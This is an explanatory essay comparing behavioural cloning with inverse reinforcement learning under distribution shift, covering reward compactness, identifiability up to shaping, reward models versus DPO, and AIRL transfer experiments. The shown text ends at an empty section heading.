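# Causal confusion in imitation learning and in learned rewards under distribution shift

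## Copying a policy, inferring a reward, and the claim that rewards transfer better

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of a demonstrator, usually a person, doing it. Researchers use it for robots, self-driving cars and language models, mostly where good behaviour is easier to show than to specify. Behavioural cloning, one of the two main approaches, trains the program to copy the demonstrator's actions. The other, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers from the actions what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and then trains the program to achieve that.

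The argument for inferring a demonstrator's goal when conditions are likely to change is as old as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). For example, a driver still wants the same things on a new road, even though a record of what she did on the old one may not help there. The argument has several parts, each of which could be true or false independently.

### One commute and the terms for it

Suppose a woman drives the same four miles to work every morning while a computer records the camera images, the car's speed, and her steering and pedal use. The program that will take over the driving is the *agent*. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed, the colour of the next light, and the people and vehicles nearby. An *action* is something the agent does, such as braking or turning the wheel. The *dynamics* give the probability that an action taken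 in one state leads to another. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A *demonstration*, also called a trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions in one recorded drive.

A *reward function* is a rule that scores states or actions (or, for a language model, whole outputs), and an optimiser looks for behaviour with a high total score. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what a highway driver trades off: a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, not too many lane changes. They model the reward as a weighted sum of such features,

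R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w holds their weights. They also admit that, although they can drive, they could not confidently write down the weights for driving well. The *true reward* is the one the demonstrator or designer actually cares about, whatever a program later learns in its place.

### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning treats the logs as a prediction problem. The input is the state, the correct answer is the action the driver took, and training adjusts the policy's parameters θ until its predictions fit. For a policy that gives each action a probability, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the usual objective as the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. Averaged over N recorded pairs of state and action, that is

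L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ).

Suppose she braked at a red light. A policy that gave braking a probability of 0.9 there adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a policy that gave it 0.1 adds about 2.3. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), mentions other losses that can be used instead, including squared error. None of these losses contains a term for why she braked, or for what would have happened if she had not.

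### Inferring the reward

IRL starts from the same logs. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem roughly as finding the reward function that best explains the behaviour, given the states, the actions, the dynamics and a set of demonstrations. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so "best explains" also needs a definition.

One influential definition comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who developed it for real driving data, which they describe as noisy and imperfect. Write φ(τ) for the features summed along a whole trajectory τ, so that its total reward is w · φ(τ). The model gives each trajectory the probability

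P(τ | w) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every trajectory the driver could have taken, so that the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories are exponentially more likely the higher their reward. If one route scores two points more than another, the model makes it e², or about 7.4, times as likely, and routes with equal scores come out equally likely. This leaves room for human error. A driver who misses her turn one morning does not rule out the hypothesis that she wants to get to work quickly; she only lowers its likelihood a little.

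Learning then chooses the weights w that give the recorded drives the highest probability. The gradient of a drive's log-probability with respect to w is φ(τ) minus the average φ under the model. The search therefore stops when the modelled driver, on average, does as much hard braking and spends as much time in the middle lane as the real one.

This simple form of the formula suits a world where each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, researchers use maximum causal entropy IRL, a variant in which the modelled driver cannot base its actions on random outcomes that have not happened yet. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

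All of this yields a scoring rule, which cannot steer a car. A further step has to find the policy with the highest expected total,

π = argmax E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the discount factor γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error; a planner can do it by calculation if it has a model of the dynamics. In most IRL algorithms, as Gammelli and colleagues describe them, the two steps alternate: update the reward, re-optimise the policy for it, and repeat until the process converges. IRL therefore usually needs something that cloning can do without, namely a simulator, a model of the dynamics or a real car to practise in.

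Abbeel and Ng's own algorithm shows most clearly how much the result depends on optimising a policy. It uses a policy's *feature expectations* μ(π), the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If the reward is linear in the features with weights w, the policy's expected return is w · μ(π). The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, optimises a new policy for those weights, and repeats both steps until the margin falls below some small ε. A suitable mixture of the policies found then has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. If her true weights are on a bounded scale and the chosen features capture everything she cares about, the mixture's return is also within ε of hers, whatever those weights are.

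That guarantee is strong, but it covers only performance under the dynamics in which she drove. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm need not recover her true reward, since it only has to match her features.

### Three ways for conditions to change

*Distribution shift* means any difference between the situations in the training data and those encountered in use. The term covers at least three different things that could go wrong on the commute.

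The agent's own errors can cause the shift. Suppose the cloned policy steers slightly too far to the right. The woman never let the car get near the kerb, so the logs contain no example of how to recover, and the next action is worse than the last. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how unfamiliar states make the policy less accurate, which leads it into even less familiar states. Accuracy on the logs is a poor guide to how bad this will get. A policy that is right 99 times in 100 and makes ten decisions a second errs about once every ten seconds, and the damage depends on whether it can recover. *Physical AI* makes the same point about robots, whose slightly misaligned grasps can produce observations that no demonstration covered.

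The standard remedy is a form of on-policy learning, in which the learner trains on situations that its own actions produce. In each round of DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the best-known such method, the learner drives, the expert labels the states it reaches with the actions she would have taken, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset.

A correlation in the surroundings can also break without any driving error. Suppose the commute passes a school. The woman slows down when children are crossing, and on every recorded morning the crossing guard's yellow van is parked at the roadside while they cross, so both the children and the van predict that she slows. The van is a *spurious correlate*, meaning that it accompanies the right action in the data without causing it. A policy that relies on the van will seem faultless until the morning the guard comes by bicycle. The car is in its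 lane that day, its brakes work as before, and only the combination of familiar objects in view is new.

A copied policy can also fail when the dynamics or the agent's body change. In a heavy truck, or in the same car on ice, braking at the usual spot no longer stops the vehicle before the crossing. Gammelli and colleagues note that a policy that is optimal for the expert may not be optimal for an agent with different dynamics, shape or capabilities, so copying the expert more accurately does not help. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, point out that disturbances and imperfect models of the system cause a shift even when the learner imitates the expert perfectly. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) addresses a particularly hard version, in which the learner trains entirely offline and the dynamics may then change in any way. For safety,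 its policy can decline to act.

The robotics literature does not always divide distribution shift this way. Gahlawat and colleagues group its sources into policy error and a second category of disturbances and model error, and the guard's bicycle fits neither. It needs a separate category, because a controller that copes well with ice could still speed past the children. Calling a method "robust to distribution shift" is therefore not very informative without specifying the kind of shift.

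### Where the claim comes from

The claim that rewards transfer better goes back to Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, which introduced IRL. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the point that a reward function is inherently more transferable than the observed agent's policy. They explain that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different amount of noise in how actions turn out, leaves the reward unchanged but will probably make the learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it. If the new environment contains additional states, a designer probably only needs to extend the reward to them, but might have to discard the policy.

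Two years later, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for the problem and made the often-quoted claim that the reward function, rather than a policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). The Gradient explains that a reward quantifies how good or bad actions are, so once the right reward is known, standard reinforcement learning can find the policy, and the details of how the human drove no longer matter.

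Abbeel and Ng use almost the same words in 2004. They present the idea as a presupposition on which the entire field of reinforcement learning is founded, rather than as a result, and say that, given it, learning the reward seems the natural approach. Their argument against direct copying is more specific. They say that blindly following the expert's trajectory would not work on a highway, because the pattern of traffic is different each time.

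The idea that rewards transfer better than policies still appears in textbooks. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's example routes. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, and can fail at intersections the expert never visited. An IRL learner could pick up what the expert's routes had in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and look for similar roads elsewhere.

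In these examples, the noise, the set of states, the traffic or the part of town changes. None of them involves a correlation that held during the demonstrations but not afterwards. The claim that IRL is also the better choice in the bicycle example therefore goes beyond what Russell and Ng wrote.

### The argument in four premises

With that addition, the argument runs as follows.

1. A reward function is a shorter description of a task than a policy.
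2. A learner can recover the reward from demonstrations well enough to optimise it anew when conditions change.
3. Cloned policies depend on spurious correlates.
4. Inferring the reward avoids that dependence.

The conclusion drawn from them is that, under distribution shift, a learner that infers a reward and optimises it will score higher on the true reward than one that clones the policy.

Premise 1, that a reward describes the task more briefly than a policy does, is what Ng and Russell mean by "succinct". In the commute example, the reward is half a dozen weights, while the policy is a rule that covers every situation the car could be in. The hope is that a shorter description can hold fewer of the coincidental details of one road.

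The important word in premise 2 is "anew". Abbeel and Ng's guarantee lets a learner match the demonstrator in the environment where she drove, using a reward that may differ from hers. For transfer, optimising the inferred reward again on the icy road or in the heavy truck must also produce behaviour she would still approve of. Transfer also assumes that the newly trained policy will keep pursuing that reward in situations its training did not include. When a policy stays competent but pursues something else, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

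Premise 3 is an empirical claim about cloning. The failure it describes is called *causal confusion*, in which the learner relies on a spurious correlate as if it were the cause. Preferring IRL for this reason also requires premise 4, which is the furthest of the four from anything in the original statement. Both methods learn from the same logs, in which the children and the yellow van always appear together. Premise 4 holds only if the reward that IRL infers from those logs penalises speed near children and not speed near yellow vans.

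## Whether a reward is a shorter description than a policy

Whether the reward or the policy is shorter depends on what one counts. A robot on a small grid is enough to show this.

### One goal cell and ninety-nine moves

Suppose a robot on a ten-by-ten grid can step north, south, east or west and should reach one goal cell quickly. A reward function for this task can give 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else. Writing it down means naming one cell out of 100, which takes about 7 bits. A policy written as a table lists a move for each of the other 99 cells, at 2 bits a move, or 198 bits in total. On a thousand-by-thousand grid, the goal takes 20 bits and the table takes about two million.

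A table is a wasteful way to write a policy, though. On an open grid, the rule "go along the row to the goal's column, then along the column to the goal", together with the goal's position, is a complete policy. Walls make the policy harder to compress, because the best moves then depend on the layout. But the reward doesn't contain the layout, so the robot also needs a map of the walls, at up to one bit per cell, and a planning algorithm to turn the reward into moves. The total is then seven bits for the goal, as many as a hundred for the map and some code for the planner, which is not obviously shorter than the table's 198 bits.

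The same accounting works for any task. A planner that takes a reward and the dynamics and returns the best policy is itself a program that generates the policy. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x, known as the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Then

K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(T) + K(planner) + c,

where T is the dynamics and c is a small constant for joining the parts. A policy that is optimal for a short reward in a simple world therefore has a short description as well, however large its table. That description may be slow to run, since the planner has to work out what the table would supply at once.

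A reward is a shorter description than a policy when the dynamics and the planner are supplied separately. If the designer has a good simulator, the demonstrations don't need to show where the walls are, so they only have to determine the 7 bits that specify the reward. If the walls later move, the robot needs a new map, but the 7 bits stay the same. Ng and Russell's description of the reward as "succinct" is most convincing in this case.

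### A convention with long reasons

The commuter's habit of keeping to the right-hand side of the road is much shorter to describe as a policy than as a reward. The policy takes one bit, while her reasons take far more. She keeps right because oncoming drivers keep to their own right, the law requires it, and she wants to avoid injuries, fines and delays. A reward built from those concerns has to weigh them against each other, and a planner has to predict the oncoming traffic before it can derive the habit.

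One way to shorten the reward is to give one point for being on the right and none for being on the left. This reward is as short as the policy because it is the policy rewritten as a score. Any policy can be rewritten this way, but doing so defeats the purpose of having a reward. The shortest reward that fits the behaviour can be the one that transfers worst. In Britain, the long reward plus a model of British traffic produces driving on the left, while the short reward sends the car into oncoming traffic.

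### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; published at NeurIPS 2018) use the same trick in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* to prove a more general result. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward and the planner p is a function that turns a reward into a policy, with all of the person's biases and mistakes included. A pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume an observer who already knows the whole policy and environment, so that more data cannot help, and ask whether choosing the simplest pair that explains the policy would reveal what the person wants.

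Three pairs fit any policy at all:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner carries out π whatever the reward is. The commuter wants nothing and drives by rote.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward. At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing.
- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. She hates everything she does and always chooses what she hates most.

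None of these is a sensible account of a driver, yet all of them are close to the shortest possible. Applying p to R gives π, so no pair that explains π can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each pair in the list adds only a line or two of code to that program. (How much code depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to languages that can express such basic operations briefly.)

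They also show that simplicity barely distinguishes a reward from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of a reward and then applies p, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If a commuter who wants to reach work explains the data, so does one who wants to stay away from work but plans as if the goal were reversed. The second explanation is longer by only two minus signs. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of a few bits doesn't rule out either explanation.

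Their stronger claim, that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. They support it by pointing to how much detail a sensible pair must contain. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the planner has to specify by how much. They add that people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour. These reasons are weaker than the proofs, because a pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest program that generates a complicated policy. The laws of physics are also complicated, and physicists have not finished finding them, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding them. The sign reversal does not depend on the conjecture, since it holds even if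 the sensible pair is the simplest of all.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Minimising only the length of the reward selects the reward that is zero everywhere. If running time also counts, the rote planner still takes no longer than running π itself. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about how people plan or what they are likely to want, which observation alone cannot supply. Maximum entropy IRL includes one such assumption, that the demonstrator is noisily rational. This rules out the rote driver and the backwards one, but it can also lead the learner to infer a preference from a systematic error.

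Their poker example shows what other evidence might look like. Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that she will. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Knowing which calculation she performed would tell us which reward she has, if we could tell what the variables in her head stand for.

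For premise 1, this means that a short reward may exist even if we can't find it just by preferring short descriptions. Finding it requires the assumption about the planner.

### When the reward model is as large as the policy

Researchers can test the same question in language models. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The dynamics append that token to the text. Developers often train such models on pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. Offline methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjust the policy directly to favour the preferred answers. Online methods first train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, and then use its scores to train the policy on new answers that the policy generates. Although the data are comparisons rather than demonstrations, a learner can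 still either fit the policy directly or learn a reward first.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why the online route usually works better, even though information theory suggests that it should not. By the data-processing inequality, processing a dataset cannot add information about where the data came from. The reward model's only information about human preferences comes from the comparisons, and no human judges the fresh answers it scores. Compactness is not an obvious explanation either, because the reward model is typically the same network as the policy with the last layer replaced, so it has about as many parameters. Swamy and colleagues read Ng and Russell's argument as implicitly assuming that there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies.

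They then prove that under idealised conditions the detour changes nothing. Take two summaries, A and B, and suppose people prefer A four times out of five. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that A wins as

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

so the best-fitting rewards differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. The next stage is reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which pays the policy for keeping its choices varied. Its solution makes each summary's probability proportional to eʳ, the same exponential as in maximum entropy IRL. A therefore becomes four times as likely as B, or 0.8 against 0.2. Direct training looks instead for a policy whose log-probabilities for A and B differ by ln 4. That policy also gives 0.8 and 0.2.

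For whole texts, the theorem uses the fact that every policy defines a reward, the summed log-probability of the tokens in an answer ξ:

r_π(ξ) = Σₕ log π(aₕ | sₕ).

Swamy and colleagues call this a *local* reward model, as opposed to a *global* one, which reads the finished answer and outputs a single score. If the reward model can represent the local rewards of the available policies and no others, then fitting it to a set of comparisons gives the log-probability under the policy trained directly on those comparisons. The reinforcement-learning stage exponentiates this reward, which recovers the same policy. This holds for any amount of data, provided both stages find their exact optimum.

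A second version covers the usual case in which training also penalises drift from a starting model. The two-stage method then coincides with DPO, as long as the network can represent the ideal policies. A related theorem concerns *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the form of behavioural cloning in which a language model learns to predict the next token of example answers. SPIN is a method that contrasts each example answer with one the model wrote itself. Its linear form has the same average update as SFT, because the model's own answers contribute zero on average.

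### Why the detour helps anyway

Swamy and colleagues found that real training departs from this prediction. They trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise forum posts. From the same SFT checkpoint, they trained a policy with offline DPO and a global reward model, both on the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online version, they drew 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both versions used the same optimiser and settings, so they differed only in their training pairs. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts.

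The online version's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher across the numbers of comparisons tested. An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data.

They considered several explanations. Fresh answers might be valuable in themselves, but a model trained on the old comparisons labels them. The online method might stay closer to the starting model, but both versions used the same penalty. Extra samples might also make it easier to find a good policy even when they carry no new information, just as filling in a few more cells makes a sudoku easier. To test this, they generated fresh answers to the SFT prompts and added them to the training set. This nearly tripled its size, but the win rate hardly changed.

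Reward models might also benefit more than policies from varied data. One experiment tested this with a narrow dataset of the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. With this data, an online round starting from the SFT model did only about as well as offline DPO, but one starting from the offline DPO policy still improved that policy. Finally, reward models might cope better with unfamiliar answers. Global reward models did pick better summaries from fresh samples than local ones, but they also predicted held-out comparisons from the original distribution better, so their advantage existed before any shift and still needed explaining.

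Swamy and colleagues favour a version of the old compactness argument. In many problems, checking a solution is simpler than producing one, a difference called the *generation-verification gap*. In their example of a grid maze, a few successful routes that avoid the walls, each preferred to anything else, can teach a learner what counts as success, but learning the policy directly requires evidence about the best direction in every cell. If training tends to find simple functions first, it will find a simple reward model from fewer examples than the policy needs. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, a much smaller set than all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further idealised assumptions, learning a reward and then a policy is equivalent to training the policy directly within that smaller set.

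If the hypothesis is right, the online advantage should shrink when producing an answer is no harder than checking it. One of two tests used summaries of only two words, which leave almost nothing to plan, and the advantage fell to about 1 percentage point. The other used ROUGE-L as the score, which counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in order. A checker for that score has to store the reference summaries, and anything that stores them can copy them out. In this test, the online round gave no improvement. The policy had not reached a ceiling, because a further pass of offline training raised the score slightly.

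These tests are stronger evidence than the elimination of rival hypotheses, because the hypothesis could have failed them. However, they changed several things at once. For example, GPT-4o or ROUGE-L supplied the labels instead of people. All of the experiments also involve summarisation with one family of models. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

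### Copying demonstrations fits a reward too

If every policy defines a reward, one might suspect that behavioural cloning has been learning a reward all along. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a version of this for SFT. They compare it with inverse soft-Q learning, an IRL method that searches over a function Q(s, a) in place of the reward. Q(s, a) is the reward for an action plus the value of what can follow it. The value of a state is V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), and the policy is given by

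log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Without a penalty on the reward or discounting, the IRL method maximises the expert's average of

Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀).

In a text, each state leads to exactly one next state once the token is chosen. One can therefore add and subtract V(sₜ) at every step, and all the values cancel except at the two ends. The final state has value zero, and the V(s₀) that remains cancels the one already there. This leaves Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ), which is precisely what SFT maximises. The same algebra recovers a reward for every token:

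log π(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

The value terms change when a policy collects its reward without changing which policy is best, so the log-probabilities can stand in for r.

That weakens the contrast between copying and inferring, but it does not give the copied policy the advantages of a compact reward. This reward has as many parameters as the policy, because it is the policy. It is a graded version of the reward that the commuter gets for doing what she does. Reinforcement learning on it with the matching entropy bonus would return the SFT model, for the reason given in Swamy and colleagues' theorem. A spurious correlate that the cloned policy relies on will also affect the reward.

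Li and colleagues did get improvements from a modified reward. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 example answers and saved a checkpoint of each halfway through. Their reward for a token is its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under the checkpoint, so it measures how much the second half of SFT raised that token's log-probability. Models trained further on this reward beat the SFT models in all twelve comparisons (four models on three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as judge), with win rates between 55% and 67%. Models trained on the plain log-probabilities lost to the SFT models in eleven of the twelve. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every additional token lowers the total, and the policy learns to stop early. The gains therefore came from subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability, which the equivalence does not imply.

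They also prove that the error in the policy bounds the error in the recovered reward, which would make the reward at least as reliable as the policy. But the proof requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, and the equivalence with SFT assumes there is none, so the bound does not directly cover the case they use it for.

### Where compactness comes from

Parameter counts explain little here. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes to choose the best of several sampled summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This fits the idea that a good summary is fairly simple to recognise, whatever the size of the network that learns to recognise it.

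How a network produces its score can also matter. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of an answer, with implicit ones, which use the log-probability of the answer relative to a starting model. The two can share the same network, data and loss, but implicit models tend to rank answers less accurately. A natural explanation is that they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

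Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones without becoming likely to write correct ones. It can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), where β is a scaling constant. If δ/β = 5, that factor is about 148, so a model that initially wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts could still need about seven billion attempts after training.

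They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained as an implicit reward model could not write a single correct route, but it ranked correct routes above incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs. The explicit version did so in 98.0%.

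This undercuts one part of Swamy and colleagues' explanation, that local, or implicit, reward models predict preferences less well because they must learn something more complex. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit models' sensitivity to wording. Training an implicit model to raise its score for one answer may leave its score for a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. In experiments with six language models, the implicit versions were less accurate than the explicit ones when answers were paraphrased or translated, but matched or beat them when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Sensitivity to wording might also explain the ROUGE-L result, since ROUGE-L counts exact words and so does not put a model with that sensitivity at a disadvantage. Neither group ran an experiment that separates the two explanations for summarisation.

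Premise 1 therefore holds for some tasks and some learners. It is most plausible when success takes many steps but is easy to recognise, when the learner gets the dynamics from another source, and when training favours simple scoring rules. It fails for conventions like keeping right, and is weak when one step completes the task. Even where it holds, a short reward may not be the true one. A penalty for speeding near yellow vans is about as short as one for speeding near children.

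## Whether an inferred reward transfers to changed conditions

Suppose the commuter's reward is short, and the learner correctly models her as noisily rational, as in maximum entropy IRL, and has observed her long enough to determine her policy exactly. It still can't identify her reward, because many different rewards produce the same driving on the old roads. Some of these rewards produce bad driving on new roads, so Premise 2, that a learner can recover the reward well enough to optimise it anew, depends on which one it infers.

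### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

The rewards that remain differ by *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Pick any function Φ that assigns each state a number, its potential, and change the reward r to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. The agent receives the potential of each state it enters and pays it back on leaving, so along any route the additions cancel. Only the potential of the starting state is left over, and no action can change that. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

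Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review several proofs that a noisily rational expert's policy in one environment identifies her reward up to shaping and no further. Counting shows why. With 20 states and 5 actions, a table of rewards has 100 entries. A policy has only 80 free numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must sum to one. The missing 20 are the potentials, one per state. (One combination of them is harmless, since it only adds the same constant to every reward.)

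The policy shows how much better one action is than another in each state, but only under the old dynamics. Turning left may be better because the left-hand road is pleasant or because it leads somewhere quickly, and the policy alone isn't enough to tell which.

### A wall across the short route

Suppose a demonstrator can reach a goal in two steps by turning left or in three by turning right. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting, so the total reward is −2 for left and −3 for right, and she turns left.

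An action's *advantage* measures how much worse it is than the best available action, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. Turning left has an advantage of 0, turning right has −1, and every further step towards the goal has 0. An agent rewarded with the advantage also turns left, because its total is then 0 rather than −1. The demonstrations therefore fit this reward as well as they fit the true one.

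The inferred reward is the true reward with shaping added. Each cell's potential is the best total reward obtainable from it, which is −2 at the start, −1 in the left-hand cell and −2 in the first right-hand cell. Turning left then gives a reward of −1 + (−1) − (−2) = 0, and turning right gives −1 + (−2) − (−2) = −1.

Suppose a wall then blocks the left-hand route, so that an agent that turns left stays where it is. Under the true reward, each push at the wall scores −1, while the right-hand route scores −3 in total and reaches the goal, so the agent turns right. Under the advantage reward, each push scores 0 and turning right scores −1. Pushing forever therefore totals 0, which is better than turning right, so an agent optimised again for this reward follows the old policy and stays at the wall.

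The reward fails to transfer because the old dynamics are built into it, not because of the shaping alone. The 0 for turning left includes credit for getting one step closer to the goal, and the learner stored that credit as a fixed property of the action. If it had stored the formula and applied it to the state the agent actually reached, each push would have scored −1 + (−2) − (−2) = −1, and the agent would have turned right.

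### A reward that depends only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to keep the dynamics out. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a policy and a *discriminator* in alternation. The discriminator sees a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrations rather than from the policy. The policy learns to fool it. The discriminator has a special form,

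D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

in which π is the current policy, so that f is the only part left to learn. The policy's training reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. In other words, f acts as the reward, and the other term is an entropy bonus.

Suppose that at the fork in the route, a noisy demonstrator turns left 73% of the time and the current policy does so 50% of the time. The best possible discriminator gives a left turn a probability of 0.73/(0.73 + 0.50), or about 0.59, of having come from the demonstrator, which requires exp f = 0.73. So f is ln 0.73 = −0.31 for left and, by the same reasoning, ln 0.27 = −1.31 for right. Right scores one point less than left, as in the advantage table. Fu and colleagues prove that when training succeeds, an unrestricted f always equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is her advantage function.

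Their remedy is to split f into two parts,

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h can absorb any shaping, and after training the learner discards h and keeps g. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot assign a score to an action such as turning left. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, g recovers the true reward up to a constant.

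They call a reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. Their main theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that all states in the environment are linked. Two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under these assumptions, a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if it depends only on the state and reproduces the expert's policy.

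If the demonstrator at the fork can only move forward, her choices fit a right-hand route with a penalty of 1 in each of its two cells, but also one with a penalty of 2 in the first cell and none in the second. The difference would matter if someone opened a door straight into the second cell. Letting her wait in any cell links all the cells and helps distinguish the two possibilities, because how readily she waits in a cell depends on its penalty.

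### Mazes and a crippled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where acting in one state earned a point. The version with a state-only reward recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour after they replaced the dynamics. The version whose reward could depend on the action learned a shaped advantage and did only slightly better than acting at random under the new dynamics.

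In one of the simulated control tasks, a point moves through a small maze and has to pass a wall on the left during training but on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the agent to follow its old path into the wall, as in the example above.

Another task used a four-legged "ant" that learned to run forwards. In the test, the ant's two front legs were shrunken and disabled. A policy optimised for the state-only reward learned to turn the body around and crawl with the hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. A policy trained on the healthy ant by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which imitates the demonstrations without producing a reusable reward, scored −58.8 and failed to move forward.

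The ant result shows that a learned reward can transfer to a drastically changed body, though the policy trained on it earned less than half the available score. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because only the AIRL policy was trained with the damaged legs. The maze is better evidence that the form of the reward matters, since the action-dependent version of AIRL was also retrained in the new maze and still failed.

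Restricting the reward to depend only on state can lower performance when conditions stay the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811. A likely reason is that the true reward penalizes effort, which depends on the action. If so, the task violates the theorem's assumption that the true reward depends only on state.

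### When the expert's choices hardly matter

The theorem also assumes that the learned reward reproduces the expert's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the match is only approximate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed a small example in which an approximate match has disastrous results.

An expert moves between two states, 0 and 1, and earns a point whenever she is in state 1. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75%, whatever she does. In another, that probability is 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises it slightly. Since her actions have little or no effect, she chooses almost at random in both. An expert with the opposite reward, who loses a point in state 1, would choose in almost the same way, so that reward also fits both sets of demonstrations nearly perfectly. But in a new environment where an agent could choose whether to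 stay in state 1, one with the opposite reward would prefer to leave.

The 75% environment is also a counterexample to the AIRL theorem as Fu and colleagues state it. The true reward and its opposite both depend only on the state, and the states are linked because each can lead to either one. The two rewards produce exactly the same random policy, but they are not interchangeable under other dynamics. The theorem seems to need the expert's actions to determine which of the linked states she reaches, as they do in a deterministic environment. When chance determines this instead, her choices don't reveal which state she prefers.

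### Demonstrations in more than one environment

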